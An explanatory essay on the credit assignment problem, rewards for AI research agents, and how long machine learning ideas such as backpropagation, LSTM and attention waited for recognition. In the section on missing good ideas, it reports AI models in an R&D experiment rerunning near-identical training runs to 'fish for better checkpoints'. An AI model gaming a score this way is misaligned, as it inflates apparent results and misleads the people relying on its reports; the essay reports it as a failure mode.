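# Delayed recognition of machine learning ideas and the problem of rewarding research agents

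## What is the credit assignment problem, and how does it apply to research ideas?

Credit assignment means working out which earlier choices deserve credit or blame for a later outcome. The term comes from artificial intelligence, particularly machine learning, where a system improves through data or experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. A chess program that wins after sixty moves has only the win as feedback for judging those moves, each of which may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

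Scientific research poses a similar problem, with much longer delays. A researcher picks an idea, publishes it, and may wait ten or twenty years before anyone can tell whether it mattered. In machine learning, some of the methods underneath current AI systems saw little use for years after publication, while other results won praise at once and later failed to hold up. The difficulty of judging ideas early has become a practical problem because AI companies are now building research agents, which are AI systems that propose, run or judge research with some independence. Training such an agent requires a reward signal, a number that training is meant to increase. Someone has to set that number for ideas whose worth may not be clear for another decade or two.

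### Learning from reward

The credit assignment problem is most explicit in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts on an environment. Each choice the agent makes is an action. After an action, the environment may send back a reward, a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and it learns by changing the policy to get more reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, so it has to try actions and see what rewards follow.

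Since an action can pay off long after the agent takes it, the quantity to maximise is the return: the rewards from a given moment onward, added up. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} R(S_k, A_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the state of the environment at step $k$, $A_k$ is the action, $R$ is the reward, and $T$ is the horizon, the step at which the counting stops. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, lets later rewards count for less. Take a game that pays 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, and set $\gamma$ to 1. Every move in a won game then has a return of exactly 1, including the blunder that the opponent failed to punish.

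Pignatelli and colleagues use a toy environment to illustrate the problem. The agent makes a series of two-way choices and earns a reward of 1 if it ends up in one particular square. The first choice alone determines where it ends up. The later choices are closer to the reward but don't affect it, so a learner that credits whatever came just before the reward will credit the wrong choice.

The usual remedy is to estimate the value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from there on. A good estimate lets the agent learn before the game is over. Arthur Samuel's early checkers program worked roughly this way. At each move, it compared its quick score for the position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead, and learned from the difference.

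### Which step, and which part

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, posed the credit assignment problem in 1961. In a complex game, he wrote, "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", and the learner has to divide the credit among them. He thought that dividing it equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth of the credit, would work only where the decisions hardly depend on one another.

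Minsky's cautionary example was a program by R. M. Friedberg that was meant to learn programming. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and reinforced the individual instructions that had appeared in successful ones. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed the practice of reinforcing instructions individually, because the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that function together.

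Later work divides the problem into temporal and structural credit assignment. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* defines temporal credit assignment as finding which actions in a sequence of experiences contributed to the outcome. Structural credit assignment is finding which components or internal decisions produced a single action. If a chess program loses, temporal credit assignment might identify move 23 as the mistake, and structural credit assignment might identify which part of the program's evaluation made that move look attractive.

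Backpropagation is the standard solution to the structural problem in a neural network, which is a large web of simple units joined by adjustable connections. As *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023) explains, the procedure starts from the error at the network's output and works backwards, layer by layer. It uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much a small change to each connection would have changed the error. This works because the engineer knows every operation between input and output, and each operation has a slope. Nobody can calculate one paper's effect on the next twenty years of research in this way, because the steps between them aren't a known series of such operations.

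### Choosing an idea as an action

To carry the vocabulary over to research, treat the choice of an idea as the action and a researcher's habits of choosing as the policy. The return is whatever value the idea turns out to have: other people's use of it, the systems they build on it, the further ideas it leads to. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, make this literal. They define the potential impact of a paper $p$ as

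$$I(p) = \mathbb{E}[c_1(p)] + \mathbb{E}[c_2(p)] + \mathbb{E}[c_3(p)] + \dots$$

where $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations the paper receives in year $t$ after publication, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected number. A citation is a reference in one paper to an earlier one.

The horizon in this definition is infinite, so nobody can observe the quantity. In practice, Tong and colleagues stop after a finite number of years, $N$, and the choice of $N$ can change which paper scores higher. For example, one paper might gather 50 citations a year for three years and then none, while another gathers 2 a year for ten years and 200 a year after that. The first paper leads 150 to 10 after five years and 150 to 20 after ten, but the second passes it in the eleventh year and stays ahead.

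The analogy is loose in places, because a program can replay a game millions of times under the same rules, but an idea enters a field only once. No one can observe what would have happened without it. Perhaps somebody else would have published it six months later. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the feedback in most real decision problems as "noisy, delayed, and with little or no information about the causes", and research is close to the worst case in all of these respects.

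The structural half of the problem is at least as hard. Credit for a language model that works today is shared among its training algorithm, network design, chips, data and a very large number of people. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, suggests viewing the research community itself as a deep network of scientists who influence one another. His survey, with 888 references, is an attempt to assign credit by hand. He followed citations backwards from recent results and, because many papers fail to acknowledge earlier work, also consulted numerous experts. Even with half a century of hindsight, he warned that familiarity with his own group's research had surely biased the result, and he called the survey a snapshot of "an ongoing credit assignment process".

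### Four dates in the life of an idea

Arguments about neglected ideas often go wrong because people confuse four dates that can be decades apart: when someone first stated the idea, when someone first demonstrated it convincingly, when the field widely adopted it, and when the originators received credit. Schmidhuber places the development of backpropagation in the 1960s and 1970s, its application to neural networks in 1981, and wide attention to deep networks only after 2000. His own group developed LSTM, a network design with a built-in memory. He dates the method to 1995 and the first official competition wins by networks of that general family to 2009.

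Recognition lag is the time between an idea's first publication and its wide acceptance as important. A long lag doesn't necessarily mean the idea was neglected, because the field may have had little reason to act until someone demonstrated it convincingly. The case for neglect is much stronger if that demonstration came early and nobody followed it up.

Correct credit matters most to the originators of an idea, because a field can use a method while crediting the wrong people for it. But misplaced credit also harms a system that learns from citations. If later papers all cite a popular restatement instead of the original, the training data labels the original as unimportant and the restatement as important, though both contain the same idea.

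### What stands in for later value

An engineer who wants to train a research agent this year needs a proxy, a quick and measurable stand-in for an outcome that is slow or hard to measure. The most readily available proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules used to compare systems. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. But a benchmark can no longer rank good systems once they all pass it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models' SWE-bench scores rose from low single digits to near-perfect in two years.

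A benchmark score for a new method means little without a baseline, the existing method it has to beat. The comparison also has to account for compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, which researchers often measure in GPU-hours (hours of work by a graphics processor). If a new method scores higher than its baseline but uses ten times the compute, the extra compute may explain the higher score.

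For some tasks, the score closely measures what we want. Tong and colleagues point to mathematics and programming, where an answer key, a set of tests or a formal proof checker can supply the reward. Most research ideas have no such checker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) makes the same point about AI safety, where progress on many questions "cannot be evaluated with verifiable rewards".

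When no checker exists, engineers train a reward model to predict a judgement or an outcome, and use its predictions as the reward. Chatbot developers have long done this with human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to score well on those predictions. The reward model can score answers continuously and at little cost.

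Tong and colleagues replace those human raters with the scientific community. They pair papers from the same field and year, and train a model named Scientific Judge to pick the one with more citations. A second model, Scientific Thinker, reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge compares every pair of proposals, and each proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Scientific Thinker is the policy, each proposal is an action, and Scientific Judge provides a reward that would otherwise take years to arrive. This removes the delay by using citations as a proxy for value and a model's prediction as a proxy for citations, without running any experiments.

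Reward models do not transfer easily from one kind of judgement to another. *IdeaReward* (2026) tests how well their judgements of research ideas match peer reviews, later impact and human annotation. Eight general-purpose reward models picked the better idea in 44 to 52 percent of the pairs based on reviews or impact, where chance would give 50 percent. In 1961, Minsky sketched a device that would learn which outside signals tend to accompany reward and then issue the reward itself whenever those signals appeared. He warned that the values of such a system might drift.

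### Missing a good idea, rewarding a bad one

Any of these signals can fail by giving a good idea no reward or by giving a bad idea too much. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two AI models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked for a new training technique that would beat a strong baseline. When the models got stuck, both reran nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so with enough reruns a useless method will look like an improvement. One model described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training). A reward signal based only on the best score would have rewarded these reruns.

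It is harder to notice when a good idea goes unrewarded. A method that needs bigger computers than anyone owns will do badly on every benchmark of its day. A system that counts citations in year three will give little or no credit to an idea that takes off in year ten. Statisticians would call that idea's outcome censored, because the data were collected before anyone could observe it. A data set that stops in year three will record the idea in the same way as one that never takes off.

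Rewarding fewer bad ideas tends to mean missing more good ones, and vice versa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 proposals in 1,000 are good, and that a signal rewards 80 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the rest. It rewards 8 good ideas and about 50 bad ones, so the agent learns from about six bad ideas for every good one. A stricter threshold would exclude many of the 50 and probably some of the 8. Waiting for more evidence could reduce both errors but would delay the reward.

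Rewarding a bad idea is also easier to detect than failing to reward a good one. People try to use an idea that has been rewarded, and some of them will find out if it does not work. Few people work on an idea that went unrewarded, so the evidence that it was good may never appear. Similarly, an agent in training stops proposing the kinds of ideas that earn no reward, and then has no chance to learn that it was wrong to stop.

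### Why this matters for automated research

How much this problem limits AI systems that do AI research depends on how much of the work consists of choosing ideas. Anthropic reports that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. The company also estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same fixed research problems, and the best model matched the best expert attempts with less than half the experimental compute, but it did not test the choice of problem. In Owen and Bye's experiment, agents had to find the idea as well as carry it out, and the best result reached only 15 percent of the gain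 from a method that human researchers had invented, partly because of trouble with execution. Anthropic argues that weakness in choosing ideas may matter less than it seems, because ideas that change the field arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That kind of work produces results in hours or weeks, so an agent can learn from it with ordinary rewards. Finding the rarer, field-changing ideas requires research taste, the ability to tell in advance which ideas are worth pursuing, and the training signal for taste is late and unreliable.

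## How long did backpropagation, LSTMs, attention and other ideas wait for recognition?

The belief that good machine learning ideas wait decades for recognition rests on a few famous cases. Some of those ideas did wait decades, but the dates show that others waited only two or three years. In several cases, the length of the wait depends on whether an older, partly similar method counts as the same idea.

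### Backpropagation, 1970 to 2012

Backpropagation, which traces a network's error back to its individual connections, is valuable because it takes little computation. A single backward pass calculates how every connection affects the error, and it takes about as much computation as running the network forward. The obvious alternative is to change one connection slightly, rerun the network to see how the error changes, and repeat this for every other connection. As Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, the number of runs then grows with the number of connections, which makes this method impractical for a network with millions of them.

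Control engineers were using calculations related to backpropagation in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to track how rounding errors build up in long computations and did not mention neural networks. The thesis was in Finnish, and Liu found almost no citations of it before the 2010s (*backstory of backpropagation*).

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out backpropagation for neural networks around 1971, and his troubles are the best evidence that people saw the idea and rejected it. Liu retells them from an interview Werbos gave in 1993. His thesis committee first doubted that the method would work and later told him it was too simple for a Harvard PhD. Stephen Grossberg, a neural network researcher, told him the work was either wrong or already done. Minsky would not back it, because biologists held that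 a neuron either fires or does not, and backpropagation needs units whose output varies smoothly. Werbos got his degree in 1974 by using the method to fit a model that forecast nationalism. In 1975 he gave a copy to the computer scientist Laveen Kanal, who lost track of it under other papers on his desk. A 1978 article mentioned the technique, but the appendix explaining it was cut because of page limits. Werbos described its use for neural networks at a conference in 1981. The proceedings came out in 1982, so histories give both years.

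David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 without knowing about Werbos. His collaborator Geoffrey Hinton told him it would get stuck in local minima, settings that no small change improves even though better ones exist. Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network he had helped invent that learns from random fluctuations, and he spent more than a year trying to make it work well. When he gave up, he asked his research group for volunteers to program backpropagation. All ten students refused, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend. On the first test problem the connections looked wrong to him, and he had begun to dismiss the method when he noticed that the network was making no errors.

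In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper in *Nature* that changed opinion. They showed that a network could develop useful internal features that nobody had programmed. In an interview quoted in *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023), Hinton describes a network that learned facts about a family tree. Given "Charlotte" and "mother", it output "Victoria", using features it had learned for each person. Around the same time Terrence Sejnowski trained NETtalk, a network with 18,629 connections that learned to read text aloud and appeared on prime-time television.

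The enthusiasm didn't last. Schmidhuber writes that by the end of the 1980s, extra layers rarely seemed to help, and most people used networks with only a few. In the early 1990s a rival method, the support vector machine, did better than backpropagation at recognising handwritten digits, which had been one of backpropagation's showpieces. Psychologists kept using backpropagation, but Hinton recalls that the machine learning community "really lost interest" in it.

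Opinion turned again between 2009 and 2012. In 2009 two graduate students in Toronto built a better speech recogniser with deep networks. They took the work to IBM and Microsoft as interns, a third student took it to Google, and over the next few years those companies' speech groups switched to deep networks. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group trained deep networks with plain backpropagation on graphics processors, without the separate stage of training on unlabelled data that many researchers had thought necessary. Their error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, was 0.35 percent, half that of an earlier standard network. Then in 2012 AlexNet, a network from Hinton's group, won the ImageNet photo recognition contest by a wide margin, and computer vision researchers changed their minds "almost overnight", as Hinton puts it.

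In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) counts four decades from 1970 until the field accepted backpropagation as a way to train deep networks. Those decades include sixteen years of obscurity, a few years of popularity, and about twenty years in which people knew the method well but doubted that it would work in deep networks. A reward based on expert opinion would have been close to zero in 1975, high in 1988, low in 1998 and very high in 2013, even though the algorithm had barely changed.

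### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides a small set of connections, called a filter, across an image, so it can detect the same edge or shape wherever it appears. Layers of filters alternate with layers that shrink the image and make the network less sensitive to small shifts. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced this design in 1979 with the Neocognitron. He set its connections partly by hand and partly with simpler local rules, rather than with backpropagation. Yann LeCun and colleagues combined the design with backpropagation in 1989, and during the 1990s banks used LeCun's networks to read cheques.

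Convolutional networks came into wide use only in 2012, and most accounts credit AlexNet, which was one. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, puts the turning point a year earlier, when his group's network won a traffic sign recognition contest. Its error rate was half that of people, a third of the nearest rival network's and a sixth of the best non-neural method's. On either date, general use came more than twenty years after LeCun's working system. This is a stronger case of late recognition than backpropagation, because researchers had a commercial product to look at for much of that time.

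The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a component of these networks, took even longer to gain recognition. It outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Fukushima used it in 1969, but in the 1980s researchers largely replaced it with smooth S-shaped functions, possibly because those do better in very small networks. Yoshua Bengio's group returned to ReLUs around 2010, after a student had worked with neuroscientists, and Bengio remembers that very deep networks suddenly became much easier to train.

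### LSTM

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its own previous state back in, which gives it a kind of memory. In his 1991 diploma thesis, Sepp Hochreiter, Schmidhuber's first student, explained why such networks failed to learn from events far back in the sequence. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by some factor at every step, so over many steps the signal can become too small or too large for the network to learn. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the signal to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger.

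Long short-term memory, or LSTM, keeps this factor at 1 inside memory cells, so the error can travel back without shrinking or growing. Gates, small units trained with the rest of the network, learn when to let information into and out of a cell. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) reported that the network could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart and that it solved tasks no earlier recurrent network had solved. The experiments used artificial data, though, so a reader in 1997 had a convincing analysis but no evidence about speech or text.

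That evidence came slowly, and the method changed along the way. In 1999 and 2000, Felix Gers and colleagues added a "forget gate", which lets a cell clear its memory, and this became the standard version. In 2006, Alex Graves and colleagues published a training method that lets the network learn from a recording and its transcript without anyone marking which sound goes with which letter. LSTM networks trained this way won three handwriting contests in 2009. Google used LSTM with this training method in its speech recognition in 2015 and built its translation service on LSTM in 2016. By then, LSTM accounted for more than a quarter of the compute that Google's data centres used to run trained networks. Schmidhuber adds in the lecture *Long Short-Term Memory* that computing was 100,000 times more expensive in 1997 than in 2020.

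LSTM won its first contests 12 years after its main publication in 1997 and reached mass use after 18 years. The waits are much shorter if we count from the forget gate or the 2006 training method. "LSTM" refers to a series of improvements, and no one could have judged the winning version in 1997 because it did not exist yet.

### Attention and the Transformer

Before 2014, neural translation systems squeezed a whole sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length and then produced the translation from that list. Long sentences came out badly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio let the system look back at all the input words each time it produced an output word, and learn how much weight to give each. In the form that later became standard, every input item $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both lists of numbers. The system compares a query $q$ with every key and returns a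 weighted average of the values:

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q)}{\sum_j \exp(k_j \cdot q)}$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to the keys that match best, and the division makes the weights add up to 1.

Attention came into general use two or three years after the first paper on it. Google's 2016 translation system used attention alongside its LSTMs. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published the Transformer, which drops the recurrent part and relies on attention to move information between words. OpenAI and Google both released influential language models based on the Transformer in 2018. Attention belongs on a list of long-delayed ideas only if somebody had the same idea much earlier.

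Schmidhuber maintains that he did, in March 1991. He had proposed a "fast weight" system in which one network, as it reads a sequence, writes the connections of a second network. The claim has a precise mathematical core. Take the exponential and the division out of the attention formula, and the sum rearranges:

$$o = \sum_i v_i (k_i \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big) q = Wq$$

The keys and values now appear only inside the matrix $W$, which the system can build one item at a time with $W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$. Around 2020, several groups proposed "linear" Transformers of this kind because they need less memory. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this formula is the update rule from the early 1990s. Apart from normalisation (the scaling of the numbers), linear Transformers are equivalent to Schmidhuber's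 old system.

The same derivation also shows the claim's limits. $W$ has a fixed size. If each key has 64 numbers, at most 64 keys can be fully distinct, and any more will interfere with what $W$ already holds. Schlag and colleagues derive this capacity limit themselves. An ordinary Transformer avoids it by storing every key and value separately, which uses more memory and computation. Most language models of the following years relied partly on the exponential that the rearrangement removes.

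In *Five Months in Munich*, a fairly sympathetic reply, akmaier says the 2017 paper also contributed several attention operations in parallel, information about word order, a training recipe, and calculations arranged to suit graphics processors. The origin of the term "attention" is also disputed. According to Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?*, Schmidhuber claimed to have introduced the word in a 1992 paper that never uses it. akmaier acknowledges that the word does appear in Schmidhuber's 1993 follow-up.

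A reasonable test for such claims is whether a competent reader of the earlier paper could have built the later system without inventing anything else. Linear attention passes this test, so recognition of the 1991 rule did take about thirty years. *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers*, a recent review, treats the rule as the basis of a current family of networks. The Transformer fails the test because its builders had to find out which combination of parts would work on large amounts of real text.

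### Who should get the credit

Schmidhuber has made similar claims about much of modern AI. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Schmidhuber regards them as a special case of his 1990 "artificial curiosity" system, in which, as in a GAN, one network gains whatever the other loses. He says the same of residual networks (discussed below) and of distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. He acknowledges that this may look like a conflict of interest, but says it is his duty to document the history because he seems to know it better than others. His dates are useful and often right. His claims that later methods are "special cases" of earlier ones are weaker, since almost any method has an ancestor if one describes it generally enough.

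Schmidhuber's longest-running dispute is with Hinton. When Hinton won the Honda Prize in 2019, Schmidhuber wrote a 6,300-word critique accusing the prize committee of crediting Hinton with other people's inventions. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) printed Hinton's answer: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had reinvented it long after people in other fields, that the 1986 paper left out earlier inventors because its authors did not know about them, and that his own contribution was to demonstrate clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations. Schmidhuber says inventors should get credit for inventing and popularisers for popularising. The two men agree about most of the facts on backpropagation, but they disagree about how much credit each kind of contribution deserves and how promptly the 1986 authors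 should have corrected the record.

The argument over credit for backpropagation returned when Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Marcus complained that the citation seemed to credit Hinton with inventing backpropagation. He quoted a message in which Grossberg named Werbos's 1974 thesis as the source of its modern form. By Werbos's account, Grossberg had dismissed the idea in the early 1970s. Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point*, saw the dispute as a sign of a deeper problem in how society rewards innovation.

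Liu separates "priority" (who was first) from "paternity" (whose work the later field descends from). Linnainmaa has only priority, Rumelhart has only paternity, and Werbos, in Liu's view, has both. Rumelhart found backpropagation independently of Linnainmaa, so neural network research would probably have gone much the same way without Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis. The thesis would therefore receive very little from a reward for causing later progress, but a great deal from a reward for good ideas. Most people want a research agent to have good ideas, but the historical record mainly contains evidence about which work caused later progress.

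### Diffusion models and mixtures of experts

Diffusion models learn to generate images by reversing the addition of noise. Training adds random noise to a picture in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo each step. The network can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the method in 2015, borrowing from the physics of systems out of equilibrium, but adversarial networks soon produced much better images. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon greatly improved the results in 2019 with a closely related approach. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training and matched the image quality of the best rival methods. By 2022 the public was using image generators such as Stable Diffusion. It took five years to reach a convincing demonstration and two more to reach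 mass use, which is a long time in machine learning but far short of decades of neglect.

Recognition of mixture of experts appears to have taken much longer. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton proposed dividing a task among several small networks, the experts, with another network setting how much each contributed. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google built a language model with up to 137 billion adjustable numbers (parameters) that ran only a few of its thousands of experts for any given word. Google built a model with more than a trillion parameters in 2021. By the end of 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model with 671 billion parameters that used 37 billion of them at a time.

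The first large demonstration came 26 years after the first paper, but the purpose had changed. The 1991 system was meant to stop different parts of a task from interfering with each other during learning, and all its experts could contribute to every answer. Shazeer and colleagues wanted a network that could store more without more calculation per word, so they left most of the experts switched off, which brings little benefit when the experts are tiny. Statisticians had used the 1991 version throughout the 1990s, so part of the apparent delay is the time before a second use of the idea made sense.

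### Ideas that caught on at once

Several ideas of similar importance were recognized right away. In December 2014, Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba posted Adam, a rule for adjusting a network's connections. It keeps running averages of each connection's recent error slopes and of their squares, and uses both to choose a separate step size for each connection. Within about two years it was a default choice, but its value was not settled. *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* reviews later work that found little advantage over older, carefully tuned methods when networks had to handle new data. Adam is still in use, and an improved version became standard for training language models.

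Residual networks, or ResNets, appeared in December 2015. They add each layer's input to its output, which gives the error signal a direct path back through the network, much as in an LSTM cell. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft won that year's ImageNet contest with them, and other researchers adopted the design almost immediately. Schmidhuber's group had published Highway Networks, which have trainable gates on the same kind of path, in May 2015. He describes a ResNet as a Highway Network whose gates are always open, but even if he is right, the idea waited only seven months for recognition.

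The Transformer also convinced people quickly. Turing Post quotes a researcher who saw the paper and immediately told labmates that recurrent networks were dead. All three ideas came with strong results on tasks people already cared about, and anyone with an ordinary research budget could try them.

### The dates compared

| Idea | First stated | Convincing demonstration | Wide adoption | Credit to originators |
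|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1969 | 2010–11 | 2012 | Partial |
| Backpropagation | 1970 (Linnainmaa), 1974 (Werbos) | 1986 | Late 1980s, again from 2012 | Linnainmaa from the 2010s; dispute continues |
| Convolutional networks | 1979 | 1989 | 2012 | LeCun: 2018 Turing Award; Fukushima: 2021 Bower Award |
| Fast weights (linear attention) | 1991 | 2020–21 | Partial, 2020s | 2021 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2021–24 | From the start |
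| LSTM | 1997 (analysis 1991) | 2009 | 2015–16 | 2010s |
| Attention in translation | 2014 | 2014 | 2016 | At once; Schmidhuber disputes it |
| Adam | 2014 | 2014 | 2015–16 | At once |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | From 2020 |
| Residual networks | 2015 | 2015 | 2016 | At once; Schmidhuber disputes it |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2018–19 | At once; Schmidhuber disputes it |

Several of these dates are judgement calls, and another historian could move some of them by a few years. In most of the slow cases, the longer wait came before the convincing demonstration. Once someone had shown the idea working well, adoption usually followed within about seven years. Convolutional networks are the clear exception, since they waited 10 years before the demonstration and 23 after it. But the pattern is partly circular, because we tend to call a demonstration convincing when it convinced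 people, which puts its date close to the date of adoption. If we counted the artificial puzzles of 1997 as a convincing demonstration of LSTM, its whole delay would come after the demonstration.

We can't use the table to estimate how often good ideas wait for recognition, because its rows aren't a random sample. People remember backpropagation partly because the story of its neglect is a good one. Suppose one field produced 100 important ideas and another produced 10, and in each field 8 of them waited more than ten years. The rate of late recognition is 8 percent in the first field and 80 percent in the second. A historian who collected only stories of neglect would find eight in each field and couldn't work out either rate from them.

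An engineer who wants a research agent to take unpopular ideas seriously needs to know instead what share of ignored ideas turn out to be good. The famous cases are even less useful for estimating that share. If 5,000 papers were ignored for ten years and 8 of them later proved important, an agent that backed ignored papers at random would be right about once in 600 tries. Histories would include all eight successes and hardly any of the other 4,992 papers.

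Hindsight also makes the delays look longer. Historians look for early versions of methods that succeeded, but not of methods that failed, and the harder they look, the earlier the first date becomes. Liu found residual connections in a diagram in a 1962 book by Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks. The delay for residual connections was therefore zero, seven months or 53 years, depending on which version counts as the first.

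There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because an idea from 2015 cannot yet have waited twenty years, and good ideas that are still unrecognized don't appear in any table. To estimate how often recognition is delayed, someone has to choose papers without regard to their later success and then follow them all. The sample could be every paper from one conference in one year, including the ones nobody read.

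## How common is late recognition when it is measured by citations?

Citation databases record which papers cite which, so anyone with access can take every paper from a given year and count the citations it received in each later year. Bibliometricians, who study such counts, call a paper a sleeping beauty if it gets few citations for years and then gets many. They call the change its awakening, and they sometimes call the later paper that drew attention to it the prince.

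Estimates of how many papers are sleeping beauties range from about 1 in 28,000 to about 1 in 35. Most of that gap comes from differences in how studies define a sleeping beauty and which papers they include in the total.

### Three measures of sleep

Scientists whose work is under evaluation sometimes say that their neglected papers are ahead of their time. To check such claims, *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) measured three things about each paper. The depth of sleep is the average number of citations per year during the quiet period. A sleep is deep if this average is at most 1, and less deep if it is between 1 and 2. The length of sleep is the number of quiet years, and van Raan tried periods from 5 to 10 years. The awakening intensity is the number of citations in the four years after the sleep ends.

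About a million articles in his database came out in 1988. Of these, 48 slept deeply for ten years and then received more than 20 citations in the next four. Another 311 did the same after a less deep sleep. From many such counts, he fitted a formula for the number $N$ of sleeping beauties:

$$N \propto s^{-2.7} \, c_s^{2.5} \, c_w^{-6.6}$$

Here $s$ is the length of the sleep, $c_s$ the citations during it and $c_w$ the citations in the four years of awakening. Requiring twice as many citations after the awakening cuts the number of cases to about a hundredth, and requiring a sleep twice as long cuts it to less than a sixth. Small changes in the thresholds therefore change the count greatly, and van Raan noted that the distribution is continuous. With milder thresholds he could find 100 to 1,000 cases a year, which he still considered few among a million papers.

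His most extreme case was a 1986 physics paper by L. J. Romans, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. The whole topic had received little attention in the meantime. Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon in 1995, and a colleague remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute.

### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, wanted a measure without thresholds. Their beauty coefficient, $B$, compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its best year:

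$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}, \qquad \ell_t = c_0 + \frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\, t$$

Here, $c_t$ is the number of citations the paper received $t$ years after publication, $t_m$ is the year with the most citations, and $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in year $t$. Each year in which the citation count is below the line adds to $B$. Dividing by $c_t$ makes a shortfall count for more when the paper had few citations, and the $\max$ prevents division by zero.

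Take two invented papers that both start with 1 citation and peak at 9 in year 4. The line is the same for both.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | |
| Late paper: citations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | |
| Late paper: contribution to $B$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Early paper: citations | 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | |
| Early paper: contribution to $B$ | 0 | −0.40 | −0.29 | −0.13 | 0 | about −0.8 |

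Ke and colleagues define the awakening time as the year when the paper's point on the graph lies farthest from the line. For the late paper, this is year 3, just before the jump.

The example also shows that $B$ can detect late recognition only after it has happened. In year 3, when the late paper's record was 1, 1, 1, 1, its $B$ was 0, the same as for a paper that stays at one citation a year forever. $B$ also measures delay relative to the paper's own peak. A paper with yearly citations of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 90 also gets a $B$ of 12, although few people would call ten citations a year neglect.

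### Twenty-two million papers

Ke and colleagues calculated $B$ for 22 million papers in the Web of Science, a database that covers most fields of research, and for about 385,000 physics papers, all with at least one citation. Most papers had a low $B$, and the number of papers fell smoothly as $B$ rose, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. The top 1 percent of papers had a $B$ of about 33 or more, and the top thousand had about 318 or more. The highest score was 11,600.

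They concluded that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional". The smooth distribution is good evidence that any cutoff is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that extreme cases are common. Human height also has no natural cutoff, yet people over seven feet tall are rare.

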